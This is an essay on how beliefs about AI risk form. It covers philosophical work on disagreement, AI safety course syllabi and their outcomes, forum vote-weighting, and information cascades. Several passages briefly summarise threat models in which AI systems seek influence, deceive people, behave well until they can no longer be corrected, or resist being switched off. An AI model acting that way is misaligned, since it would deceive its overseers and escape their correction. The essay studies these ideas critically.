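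In Elga's other version, the two schools teach different fundamental standards, and students apply them without mistakes. Ines might have learned to take an argument made of plausible steps seriously before anyone has observed the failure it predicts, and Tomas to give such arguments almost no weight until someone demonstrates the failure in a working system. Elga thinks neither has a special reason for doubt. They may be unsettled that the coin chose their standards, but Elga attributes this to the general skeptical worry that anyone's standards might be wrong, which nobody can settle from a neutral position.

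So two people who contradict each other may both say they were lucky. Elga defends this with another pair of twins, Jack and Jill. Their parents tossed a coin to decide which infant would get an injection that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. If Jill sees a video of the toss and the injection, whatever she finally concludes about God will still be a product of the toss. Then if nobody could reasonably keep a judgment after learning that a coin had shaped it, Jill could never reasonably accept what the video shows, which Elga thinks is absurd.

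### When the evidence allows two answers

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) gives another reason to let both twins keep their views. It defends permissivism, the claim that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Paleontologists who have read the same journals disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call one side irrational. It is also hard to believe that rationality requires a person to see an exact number of black ravens before concluding that all ravens are black.

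If the question about AI is like this, Ines and Tomas can both be rational. Each could still worry that their answer is false, but Schoenfield argues that this worry can't be enough to make them give it up. A perfectly rational man alone in a cave might think through the arguments about God and come to believe. If the evidence permits either answer, he has no grounds, apart from his own reasoning, to expect that he has picked the true one. A rule requiring him to drop the belief for that reason would forbid belief in every case where the evidence permits two answers, even when no teachers or communities are involved. Schoenfield holds that the only doubt that counts is doubt about whether one has reasoned rationally.

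This is less comforting for the twins than it first appears, because Schoenfield treats views formed in adulthood differently. A child raised in a religious community builds later beliefs around the early ones, so they probably fit together. A graduate student already has standards, and if a particular school changes the student's mind, the new belief may conflict with those standards without the student noticing. Ines and Tomas were both adults with degrees when they tossed the coin. The same reasoning makes Elga's second version hard to believe of an introductory course, since thirty hours of reading and discussion may persuade someone but seem unlikely to replace the fundamental way that person weighs evidence. Both twins should therefore check their present views against what they would have counted as a good argument before they started.

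Permissivism also fits some parts of the question better than others. Two careful people might reasonably differ over how much to infer from a laboratory result about systems that nobody has built yet, but not over whether an argument treats two leaps in ability as one, which is the flaw Garfinkel found in the classic case for sudden AI progress. If the twins disagree on a point like that, at least one of them has made a mistake, and permissivism is no defense for either.

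On Schoenfield's view, an applicant who doesn't yet share the graduates' standards may wait for the arguments before adopting their conclusion. A common principle in philosophy says that if you know what you will rationally believe once you have more information, you should believe it now. Suppose that the day before the course, Ines learns that nearly all its graduates end up near 20%, and she trusts that they get there rationally. If Schoenfield accepted the principle without limits, Ines would have to adopt 20% before opening the first reading, or 1% if the coin had landed the other way. Schoenfield avoids this odd result by limiting the principle to cases in which your later self will weigh evidence as you do now.

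### Reasons to expect error

Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. Vavova illustrates this with an experiment whose subjects read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They are then told by email that a video had subliminally primed half of them to misread the data. They can't reason that, because the therapy works and they believe it works, they must have been in the half that wasn't primed.

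Suppose, using invented figures, that people who saw the ordinary video judge such data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw the priming video do so 50% of the time. A subject who doesn't know which video she saw should be about 70% confident in her conclusion. A stranger who reads about the experiment has no reason to change his confidence in his own conclusions, because although he too could have been primed, only the subject has evidence that she probably was.

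To apply this to herself, Ines has to set aside her arguments about AI and look at how the course worked. If every speaker held the same view and the people who doubted it left after the second week, she should lower her confidence. If she learns that the organizers softened the frightening parts to avoid putting people off, she may have to raise her estimate, since Vavova allows for revision in either direction. Tomas should ask the same kind of question about his group, such as whether a junior member who took the danger seriously could have said so.

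Suppose neither of them finds anything of the kind, and both consider the course and the lab equally good training. Vavova and Elga disagree about this case. Vavova thinks Cohen probably did have to revise his view, provided there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. Two equally good schools had led their students to opposite conclusions, so at least one was wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Elga thinks the lack of an independent reason is a problem only if the general skeptical argument also works. Vavova's argument is stronger for AI than for Cohen's philosophy, because a catastrophe will either happen or not, and one of the two estimates will turn out to have been the better guide.

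How far to move is harder to say, and Vavova offers no formula. Even if the twins agree to meet halfway, the result depends on how they average. The simple average of 20% and 1% is 10.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 5%.

### The sceptic has a history too

Tomas might tell Ines that she only worries about AI because she took the course. She could answer that he only dismisses it because he joined the lab, and the coin makes both statements equally true. If taking the course is a reason for her to doubt her 20%, joining the lab is a reason for him to doubt his 1%. The same goes for people whose scepticism is a reaction to the worried side. Vavova mentions the staunch atheist who might have been less staunch with less religious parents. An engineer who decided the whole subject was silly after one overheated reading group is in much the same position.

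A difference between the twins has to come from independent evidence about their training. Vavova imagines that Quine was very charismatic and the Oxford philosopher A. J. Ayer a bore. Cohen could then reasonably have thought that Harvard students were more likely to follow their teachers blindly, and kept his view. He could even have learned how charismatic teachers influence students in an Oxford psychology class, since that lesson wouldn't depend on the disputed distinction. Ines may likewise use what her course taught her about groupthink to judge the course. She has less to correct than he does if the course assigned the conclusion's best critics and the lab never discussed the subject. She has more to correct if the lab argued about it every week while the course treated the conclusion as settled.

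Often the twins won't know enough to say. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up, and argues that the worry can still be a reason to do something about it. Ines could spend a month in Tomas's lab while he takes her course, and each could write down beforehand which step of the other's argument they expect to fail.

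## What introductory courses and reading lists teach

Judging whether an introductory AI safety course misled a student requires knowing what it assigned, in what order, and who led the discussions. Many of these courses derive from one reading list, which Richard Ngo wrote as a PhD student at Cambridge to rescue a struggling discussion group.

### From a reading group to 12,000 graduates

The group met to discuss a paper or blog post and was the only regular AI safety event in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the conversation and stopped coming, while the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. In November 2020 Ngo discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, and offered to write a structured introduction, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well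 as people can.

Until then, experienced people usually told beginners to talk to researchers or to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site for research posts. Each beginner formed a view of the field from different posts. One of BlueDot's founders has since written that a curriculum frames a field's problems as its designer sees them and helps other people absorb that model faster. KR had feared that newcomers would copy views in this way a few months before Ngo's list existed. The founder also thought a curriculum makes a field easier to criticize, because newcomers can see the existing ideas and notice what is missing, and the vocabulary account predicts this kind of criticism.

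EA Cambridge designed the course to spread. All ten participants in the first round, from January to March 2021, led local AI safety groups, and EA Cambridge wanted them to test the curriculum and then teach it. Ngo taught five of them, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher whose work appears several times in the core readings, taught the other five. That summer, EA Cambridge ran the course online for 168 participants with 28 facilitators. It also offered its materials to any group that wanted its own version. At least one field-building organization later wanted job applicants to have read all the main texts or to have a plan for doing so.

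Some groups now copy syllabuses that were themselves copied. BASIS, a student group, based its fall 2025 policy syllabus on one from AISST, the Harvard student group, and added material of its own. MIT's student group, MIT AI Alignment (2026), still uses the old name, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, for its eight-week course. BlueDot encourages such copying. BlueDot Impact (2026) describes running an independent version of its courses as "largely permissionless", and local groups can use its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents. BlueDot asks these groups to report any standout participants, so a student who has never applied to BlueDot can still enter its pipeline.

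BlueDot Impact began in 2022 by running alignment courses. It had trained about 5,000 people by 2025, according to its *Course portfolio vision* from that year, and it now reports a total of 12,000 in *AGI Strategy*, the page for the course where it says most people start. More than half of its graduates therefore finished in the past two years or so, which makes the recent syllabi a better guide than Ngo's original list to what most of them read.

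### A week in the course

AGI Strategy takes 25 hours, over either five weeks or five days. As in BlueDot's technical course, participants read and write for three hours each week, then meet online for two hours in a group of about eight.

In the third week, participants study how AI could cause serious harm. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* began with 55 minutes of reading across five main texts, including "Catastrophic AI Scenarios", "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and "AI-Enabled Coups". Participants then had 35 minutes to decide which threats deserved priority, before turning to one of four options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of society bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions, without any system attacking them. According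 to the times in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, which includes an outline of the whole course, working through all four options would have brought the week's preparation to almost six hours, but participants were allotted three, enough for about one option.

Someone who chose gradual disempowerment had 70 minutes of main reading and about 15 minutes for the written exercise, which is little time to examine an argument closely. Still, writing an answer before the meeting could help participants keep their own impressions independent, because they commit to an answer before hearing from the other seven people. It helps less if they have already looked at a sample answer.

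In 2021, most participants skipped the exercises or found them of little use, largely because facilitators never brought them up. BlueDot Impact says its later courses have more challenging exercises before each session, and activities during it that "drive towards our learning objectives". The effect on participants' opinions depends on whether the objective is, for example, for everyone to be able to explain a threat model or to find its weakest step.

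The facilitator has a lot of influence over which of these happens. Those who led groups in 2021 advised their successors to let participants explore ideas while guiding them in a good direction, but this advice doesn't specify who decides which direction is good. Some facilitators gave up part of that control by having participants spend the first ten minutes writing their own discussion questions and then vote for the ones they liked, so the group could raise questions that nobody at EA Cambridge had thought of. Participants also suggested working out from first principles why someone might or might not hold a given opinion, which they hoped would separate what they knew from what they merely believed.

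BlueDot later tested candidates in a mock discussion and hired Teaching Fellows to lead five to ten courses each. With about eight people in a group, one Teaching Fellow may lead discussions for 40 to 80 participants. If the Fellow always answers one objection well and never mentions another, all of those participants may finish with the same gap in their knowledge.

### Different texts, similar threats

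If shared texts were the main reason graduates think alike, courses with different reading lists should produce less similar graduates. The fourth week of MIT's course covers roughly the same topics as the third week of BlueDot's, so the two lists can be compared directly. This count treats two entries as the same text if their titles match apart from small differences in wording, and treats a summary as a separate text from the paper it summarizes. "Core" means the five core readings in MIT's *Week 4* and the five main texts that BlueDot gave every participant in March 2026.

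By that rule, the two courses share no core readings at all. A wider count takes in all 24 texts on MIT's core, recommended and further lists. On BlueDot's side it covers main and optional texts, both those for everyone and those in the options on power concentration, gradual disempowerment and critical infrastructure. That makes 21 different texts, of which four are also on MIT's lists:

- "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and "AI-Enabled Coups" are core at BlueDot and further reading at MIT.
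- "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a summary of the *AI 2027* scenario, is core at MIT and belongs to BlueDot's option on power concentration.
- "Gradual Disempowerment" is recommended at MIT and optional at BlueDot, which assigns a summary as the main reading.

The wider count matters less than it seems, because MIT assigns no work outside the weekly meetings and few participants are likely to read all twelve texts on a further-reading list.

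Overlap is much greater within BlueDot's own course. One participant might choose gradual disempowerment, which adds three main texts to the common five, while another chooses BlueDot's option on critical infrastructure, which adds five. If each person's estimate is an average of equally informative texts, as in the earlier example of core readings, their errors would correlate at about 0.56 even though they picked different topics. If everyone's errors were that closely correlated, the opinions of a thousand graduates would together be less informative than two independent opinions. This exaggerates the problem, since most participants have read other things. But a participant who goes on to BlueDot's technical course will meet some of the same texts again. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, on minimizing harm, lists four readings, and three of them come from the threat unit of AGI Strategy.

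The same calculation gives a correlation of zero between someone who read only BlueDot's core texts and someone who read only MIT's. That is surely too low, because texts with different titles can make the same argument, and the threats that the two courses cover are nearly the same:

| Course | Threat models in its week on threats | Where objections come |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's list, 2021 | Systems trained on the wrong goal; systems that learn a goal of their own and deceive people; a sudden acceleration of AI progress | No week for them |
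| MIT, spring 2026 | Power-seeking AI; bioterrorism; cyberwarfare; gradual disempowerment; power concentration | No week for them |
| BlueDot, March 2026 | AI takeover; bioterrorism and pandemics; AI-enabled coups; gradual disempowerment; collapse of critical infrastructure | No unit for them |
| BlueDot, September 2026 | Loss of control; authoritarianism; biological misuse | After the strategies, in the fourth unit |

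So graduates of the two courses in spring 2026 had read different core texts but had considered almost the same list of dangers. Few of them would be likely to bring up a danger that both courses left out. BlueDot Impact does tell applicants, in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, that the course doesn't cover algorithmic bias in hiring tools, fairness metrics or the full range of social effects of current systems, and suggests they go elsewhere for those.

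The list of dangers was narrower in 2021. Ngo's week on threats covered AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted, but not terrorists, coups or hackers. A later week on governance did include Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", about technologies that could let a few people do enormous damage. By 2026 both MIT and BlueDot had added misuse of AI. BlueDot then shortened its list, and gradual disempowerment and infrastructure collapse no longer have their own headings in the September outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*.

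Most of the texts have changed too. Of Ngo's four core readings on threats, only Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" remained in BlueDot's unit in March 2026, as an optional text under gradual disempowerment. None of the four is on MIT's list for the week. Some of the older arguments are still taught through different texts. In 2021 participants read a chapter of *Superintelligence* for the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. MIT's participants now get the same argument from a core reading by Robert Miles. Bostrom's paper on it is only recommended, so they can learn one of his main reasons for worry without reading any of his work.

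### Where a course puts its doubts

A small change to a reading list can make an assumption harder for participants to notice. The second version of Ngo's curriculum required a reading on whether people would build AI systems that pursue goals at all. In the third version, in late 2021, he made it optional. A graduate of the first round pointed out that all the required readings for that week now assumed that AI systems would have large-scale goals. This person had started the first course believing that any superintelligent AI must have such goals, because popular introductions to the subject assumed it, and had learned from one of Ngo's essays that this wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and swapped in part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that discusses it.

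This story can support both accounts. One version of the course taught someone the concept they needed to find a gap in the next version, and the designer fixed it. But for a while the gap was in the readings assigned to every participant. The earlier version did not have the gap, and participants who knew only the new list would have had more trouble seeing that anything was missing.

When BlueDot designed its AGI Strategy course in 2025, its staff interviewed more than 50 experts and found deep disagreement about what to do. Some wanted governments to control AI training centrally, mainly because they feared bad actors. Others feared concentrated power more and wanted training to be fully decentralized while society built up its resilience. BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", the principle that several independent layers of protection are safer than one, and sorted most proposals into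 layers. This let the course include people who disagreed with each other, but it also meant BlueDot had decided that the layers were needed before participants could discuss it. BlueDot wrote that people shouldn't be debating whether the layers are needed, only "how thick each one should be".

A critic might doubt that the layers are independent, or think that one of them, such as restricting who may train powerful systems, does more harm than good. A participant could raise either objection in a discussion, but would have to question the framing to do it. In March 2026 the whole fourth unit was titled "Defence in Depth". By September BlueDot had replaced it with "Strategies for the AGI Transition", which included a part on alternative strategies and one called "Examining the objections". Participants then wrote their own assessment of the situation. That order gives them some chance to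 use the objections, though by then they have spent a week on the threats and most of another on responses to them.

Objections seem to get less room at MIT. The learning objectives for the week on threats include explaining instrumental convergence and why it is central to concerns about advanced AI, but not explaining what is wrong with it. Unit 6 of BlueDot Impact's governance course is titled "Contested Questions", and an earlier exercise is called "Argue it out (with yourself)". The contested questions are about policy, such as whether anyone should slow AI development and who should do it. Participants who argue both sides may get good practice at weighing reasons without ever doubting that the danger is real.

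### Courses with other origins

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, teaches a graduate course for students who can handle proofs, probability and information theory (*CS 2881R*, 2025). Applicants also had to submit a homework assignment, according to Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Posts from the class, collected in LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025), cover jailbreaks and other attacks on current models in the third week and AI that improves itself in the sixth. The threat units at MIT and BlueDot don't cover jailbreaks or similar attacks, so a Harvard student is more likely to begin with failures that researchers can reproduce in a laboratory.

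The course was still connected to the rest of the field. Before it began, Barak asked for suggested readings online. The replies in *Call for suggestions* include research proposals from Redwood Research and *AI 2027*, which MIT also recommends. One commenter expected many students to realize AGI was coming and want advice about their lives, and proposed a text to give them. The 44 of 65 students who evaluated the course gave it an average overall score of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). These scores measure satisfaction. It would be more useful to know whether the students ended up with different opinions from BlueDot's graduates. Similar courses may soon follow, since the head teaching assistant published *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* to help other universities run them.

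The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a course called AISES based on its own textbook. The projects the course highlighted in 2025 varied widely. One participant worked on an optimization method under attack, another worked on computing power in China, and a third asked, "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" The organizers chose these as the best work and may have liked variety, so the typical project could be more predictable. The center and the student groups are not independent sources, since two of MIT's five core readings on threats come from the center.

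### What happens to the people who take them

BlueDot studied the careers of people who took its 2022 alignment course, which received 450 applications and offered 342 places. BlueDot judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, using online searches and a survey of alumni, it had counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

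Many people who took the course entered the field, but those numbers don't show how many entered because of it. Of the 105 who joined after the course began, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot says the course helped them find roles sooner. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion credits the course with all 20. Even if all 20 did enter because of the course, the other 103 of the 123 were already doing the work or already wanted to.

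The study has no comparison group, so the rise from 5% to 37% also includes the effect of anything else that drew people into AI safety during those two years. For example, ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and many people who had never heard of Ngo changed their plans too. BlueDot could have followed the 108 applicants who didn't get a place, although they may have been less committed from the start.

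Careers are also a poor measure of belief. A person can take a job in AI safety while thinking catastrophe unlikely, or conclude that it is likely and stay in another field. The closest thing to a measure of changed belief comes from EA Cambridge, which asked participants after the summer 2021 course how their perception of the risk had changed. Of the 83 who responded, 42% had become more concerned, 5% had become less concerned, 49% reported no change and 4% weren't sure.

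The vocabulary account predicts movement in both directions, so a ratio of nearly nine to one counts somewhat against it. But a sound course would produce the same ratio if its students had underestimated the danger at the start. Some of the students who became more concerned said they had come to understand the threat models better, which suggests they had followed the arguments. Others were struck by how few people worked on the problem, which might make the future look worse to someone who had already accepted the arguments. Those who became less concerned said they understood the subject better and now appreciated how much researchers disagreed.

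The form can't show whether opinions converged. The 35 people who became more concerned moved closer to everyone else if they began with low estimates, but further away if they were already the most worried. Respondents also described their earlier opinions from memory, after seven weeks of discussion, and about half the participants didn't return the form.

No provider of an AI safety course appears to have published its participants' estimates of the risk from both before and after the course. One person who blogged about taking a BlueDot course reported that their estimate rose from 10% to 50% after they imagined mass unemployment, civil unrest and an arms race. Before-and-after estimates from each member of a cohort, with a sentence of explanation, would be enough to test the two accounts against each other. To separate the effect of the course from that of the news, BlueDot would also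 need estimates from people who hadn't taken it yet, as in controlled studies of teaching in other fields.

Who applies would still matter, as it does with ARENA's surveys. BlueDot describes its intended participants as people who have read some essays, watched some talks, and don't think the companies building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well. It rejects more than half of applications and prefers people who are already applying for jobs in the field, writing, or going to events.

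### What participants say they learned

Participants' own accounts contain evidence that they both absorb course ideas and scrutinize them. Jason Collins, who had argued for years that people should hand more decisions to machines, finished the AGI Strategy course in 2026. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) found many of the threats compelling but concentrated on the one where his background might help. A large body of research since the 1950s has shown that statistical predictions can beat human judgment, and Collins still thought society should take advantage of that. But he could now also see how a long series of sensible decisions to trust the machine might end badly, so he looked for more to read and compiled his own list. This is close to what the vocabulary account predicts, because the course gave him a concept that he tested against opinions he had formed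 elsewhere.

A software engineer who wrote *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* learned about research directions and threat models that were mostly new to him. He says the unit on interpretability changed what he works on. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praises the course for treating AGI as a strategic problem, driven by incentives, coordination failures and weak institutions. Both writers describe adopting a priority or framing that the course favored. They might have good reasons, but a reader can't tell from that alone how hard they tested these views. People who publish reflections are also presumably more enthusiastic than those who dropped out.

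The anonymous comments from 2021 include more dissent. One participant concluded that the AI safety community was too insular and needed to talk to other disciplines. Another became more certain that AI safety was the wrong career. A third said the course led them to take the subject seriously and to value the kind of safety research done at OpenAI over MIRI's. This participant was taking a side in a dispute within the field, but didn't explain what had persuaded them.

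Several participants valued the meetings because people there treated the danger as real, not as science fiction. The organizers listed as a benefit of the program that participants met people they liked who took these ideas seriously and were acting on them. If participants had been dismissing the arguments for sounding silly, this may only have removed an unfair obstacle. But a pleasant group can make almost any worry feel respectable, whether the argument for it is good or bad.

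Another graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals felt better able to fit new facts into existing categories and to tell when prominent people disagreed. The same person wished the course had included more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some. If so, one advantage of copying a reading list is that a local organizer who thinks the original is one-sided can change it without asking permission.

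### Readers who did not sign up

People who choose a course on AI safety are likely to be unusually receptive to the texts it assigns. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports how a less self-selected group responded to several introductory pieces. Gates and Burns approached randomly selected researchers who had published at three leading machine learning conferences, and the 28 who took part rated the pieces from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

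The outside experts preferred technical writing by machine learning researchers for machine learning researchers. Many of them wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches and the emphasis on extreme risks. They liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt most, and pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith least. Gates and Burns thought highly of both Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces and observed that effective altruists tend to like them. Ngo had also chosen Carlsmith's writing for a course, to fill a gap in the argument by covering the question about goals.

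With 28 people, the exact order of the texts doesn't mean much. The complaints are more informative, because they suggest that researchers who want to see experiments might drop out of a course that relies on philosophical arguments.

Commenters on the study noticed that participants weren't asked whether anything had changed their minds. Steinhardt's posts may have done well because they contain little about existential risk, which left less to reject. Some commenters discussed how to make the arguments easier for researchers to accept. One was alarmed at the idea of choosing arguments for how well they persuade, and thought the only thing that should matter is whether they are true.

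Another commenter suspected that researchers were responding to status, and suggested showing them the same texts with the authors' names switched. If an essay by Cotra scored higher under the name of a famous machine learning professor, the difference would directly measure deference. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but doubted that they would have the time, money or enough willing researchers to test this.

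## How online forums spread and rank ideas

After a course ends, nobody assigns reading. A graduate who wants to keep up will probably open LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and start with the posts near the top of the page. Other users' votes largely determine which posts appear there, so many newcomers can end up reading the same essay even though no organizer assigned it.

### Votes, curators and members

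Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning well, and alignment researchers later made it their main meeting place. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the total number of points their writing has received. The more karma users have, the more their votes count. According to a table by jimrandomh and other users, an ordinary vote counts for one point from a newcomer and two from anyone with 1,000 karma. Holding down the button casts a strong vote, which counts for 1 point from someone with no karma, 6 from someone with 1,000, 9 from someone with 10,000, and at most 16.

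LessWrong gives users with more karma stronger votes. In the discussion attached to the site's *Vote Strength*, one user recalls that this was partly meant to keep a rush of new users from overwhelming the site and its culture. That aim is sensible, but the weighting gives people whose writing the community already liked more influence over which writing it favors next. The EA Forum also weights votes by karma. When users there raised the danger of groupthink, a defender of the system replied that strong downvotes mostly don't bury good, on-topic posts, which leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do.

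Heavily downvoted users also face automatic limits on how often they can post. LessWrong's staff tell newcomers that quick downvotes probably mean they have broken a norm or lack knowledge that regulars expect, which is close to what KR complained about in 2020. However, since 2022 users have been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a good objection without agreeing with it.

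Moderators also choose about three posts a week to label "curated" and email to subscribers. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 addresses, and over half the recipients usually opened the email, so a moderator could show one essay to 15,000 people.

LessWrong also has a slower check, a yearly review of older posts. Users nominate posts for two weeks, write critiques for four and vote for another two. The final vote is quadratic, so each extra unit of support for the same post uses more of a voter's budget than the last. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them, and that 196 got at least one written review and a positive total. Fifty made the final list, including six by Joe Carlsmith.

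The delay gives people time to notice that an exciting post was wrong. But the review isn't independent of the first round of voting. Strong-vote power multiplies people's review votes too. One user discussing an earlier review also pointed out that people vote for posts they have read, which are mostly the ones that high scores kept on the front page.

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team opened in 2018, is more selective. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but only members can post without approval or promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at 50 to 100 in August 2021. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to join. Several existing members usually had to be excited about a person's work first, which creates a selection effect. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator planned to read a candidate's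 comments and ask "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to explain what made a comment good. Someone who had just been approved asked why they had been accepted.

The FAQ also recommended four series of posts to beginners. One reader who came across it in late 2021 began with the first series because it was at the top, and found it a confusing place to start. This reader treated the four series as a set of core readings and for a while didn't know that anything important existed outside them.

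### How one post became a standard reference

*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) is an example of a forum post that spread widely. It describes two threat models. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as raising profit or reducing reported crime, and society slowly loses the ability to steer toward what it actually wants. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while that is useful to them, and stop once people could no longer recover from a breakdown.

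Christiano noted that none of these concerns was new. He was unsure about the second, writing "I don't know" about how often training would produce influence-seekers, and he gave a reason for reassurance as well as a reason for fear.

Christiano posted the essay on 17 March 2019 under the name paulfchristiano. Moderators curated it, and it has since collected 437 points on LessWrong. In the review of 2019's posts, 88 people voted on 116 candidates. *2019 Review* shows that the essay ranked first among the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma.

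By then, courses were starting to assign Christiano's piece. It was a core reading in the course Ngo outlined in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). MATS listed it as optional in its 2024 *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, written for a strategy fellowship in 2026, still recommends it seven years after Christiano wrote it.

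In 2021, researchers surveyed their colleagues about how an AI catastrophe would happen. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* lists five scenarios and an "other" category as the options. One scenario was called "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book, and another was called "Part 2 of 'What failure looks like'", after an essay. Respondents could disagree completely about how likely the essay's scenario was, but the essay had become part of how the question was framed. The label did not mention the doubts expressed in the essay.

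The field did not necessarily copy Christiano blindly, since people may cite his essay because it is good. One reviewer valued it for showing how the older worries could arise in a world that AI had already changed gradually. Another conceded that it had little concrete detail but found it more compelling than most descriptions of the future. Still, a reader who encounters the essay in a course, then a fellowship, then a questionnaire is seeing the same person's argument each time.

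### When votes stop carrying information

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models the information cascades that worry Coady. A numerical version of the model shows that a long run of endorsements can be worth very little as evidence.

Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each reader forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, then publicly endorses or rejects the argument. They go one at a time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence exactly balanced tosses a coin.

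1. The first reader announces her private opinion. Say she endorses the argument.
2. The second reader endorses it too if he privately agrees. If he doesn't, his opinion and hers cancel out, so he tosses a coin. Say he endorses it.
3. The third reader privately thinks the argument is flawed. Two opening endorsements happen 59.5% of the time when an argument is sound and 19.5% of the time when it is flawed, so they multiply the odds that it is sound by about 3. Her own doubt multiplies them by 3/7. That leaves a 57% chance that the argument is sound, and she endorses it.

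Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same, whatever they privately think. An outsider who sees 100 endorsements should be about 75% confident, the same as after the first two. If three readers had written down their verdicts separately and all endorsed the argument, the outsider could have been 93% confident. If the process runs long enough, the group settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, even though a majority vote of 100 separate opinions would almost never be wrong.

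A cascade like this is easy to break. If the third reader says she personally thinks the argument is flawed and is only going along with the others, a fourth reader with similar doubts will put the chance that it is sound at 36% and reject it.

Cascades start sooner when the first reader has a strong reputation. Suppose everyone knows that she is right 80% of the time, and she endorses an argument. Even a second reader who doubts the argument should then put the chance that it is right at 63% and follow her. The group is now right 80% of the time, slightly more often than before, but its verdicts together carry no more information than her opinion alone. Something similar could happen on a forum when a well-known researcher comments first.

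Unlike in the model, people on real forums can write comments explaining what they think. A vote total leaves out those explanations, and it doesn't show whether a voter checked every step of the argument or just liked the title.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether earlier votes sway later ones in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months on a social news site, they took 101,281 new comments and randomly gave 4,049 of them a single up-vote and 1,942 a single down-vote as soon as they appeared, leaving the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untouched comment, and the comments with planted up-votes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Because the votes were assigned at random, differences between the comments themselves can't explain the gap.

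Other users tended to correct planted down-votes by voting the comment up. So a crowd may be more likely to give a lucky idea too much credit than to bury a good one unfairly. The effect of planted up-votes also varied by topic, and nobody has run the same experiment on LessWrong. An early strong vote there can be worth nine points or more, and people see high-scoring posts sooner, which could make the effect larger. But LessWrong users also talk a lot about this kind of bias, which might make it smaller.

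### Whom forum users say they follow

Forum users know they copy each other on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most human work. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered a short survey asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines.

The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report estimating when computers would be powerful enough for transformative AI. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order only slightly.

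The survey's organizers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster because they thought the three people's views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Ngo had also assigned Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method as a core reading, so a graduate who named Cotra first and Karnofsky second might have been relying on the same report for both.

The sample is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Anyone could respond, so people who enjoy thinking about timelines, or are proud of having their own view, may be overrepresented. The organizers also didn't ask how much weight each person got. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, although forecasts have changed a great deal.

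People can also defer without noticing it. One reader thought they had probably answered "inside view" (their own) and later doubted it. They wrote that they had really had confusion, objections to other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. They had heard Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates secondhand, and these had shifted their own. Another commenter suggested that the survey really measured whom people claim to defer to. Both comments suggest that people deferred more than their answers implied, though only the first describes the writer's own case.

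*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an earlier piece by the survey's author, suggested a remedy. He suspected that few people who quote a date have worked one out, and that everyone was treating everyone else's date as independent evidence when it all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He wanted people who give a date such as 2040 to say how they reached it. They might have put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or they might be repeating Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most. They could also admit that they had no view and didn't know whom to trust, as the third reader in the cascade example does when she reveals her doubt.

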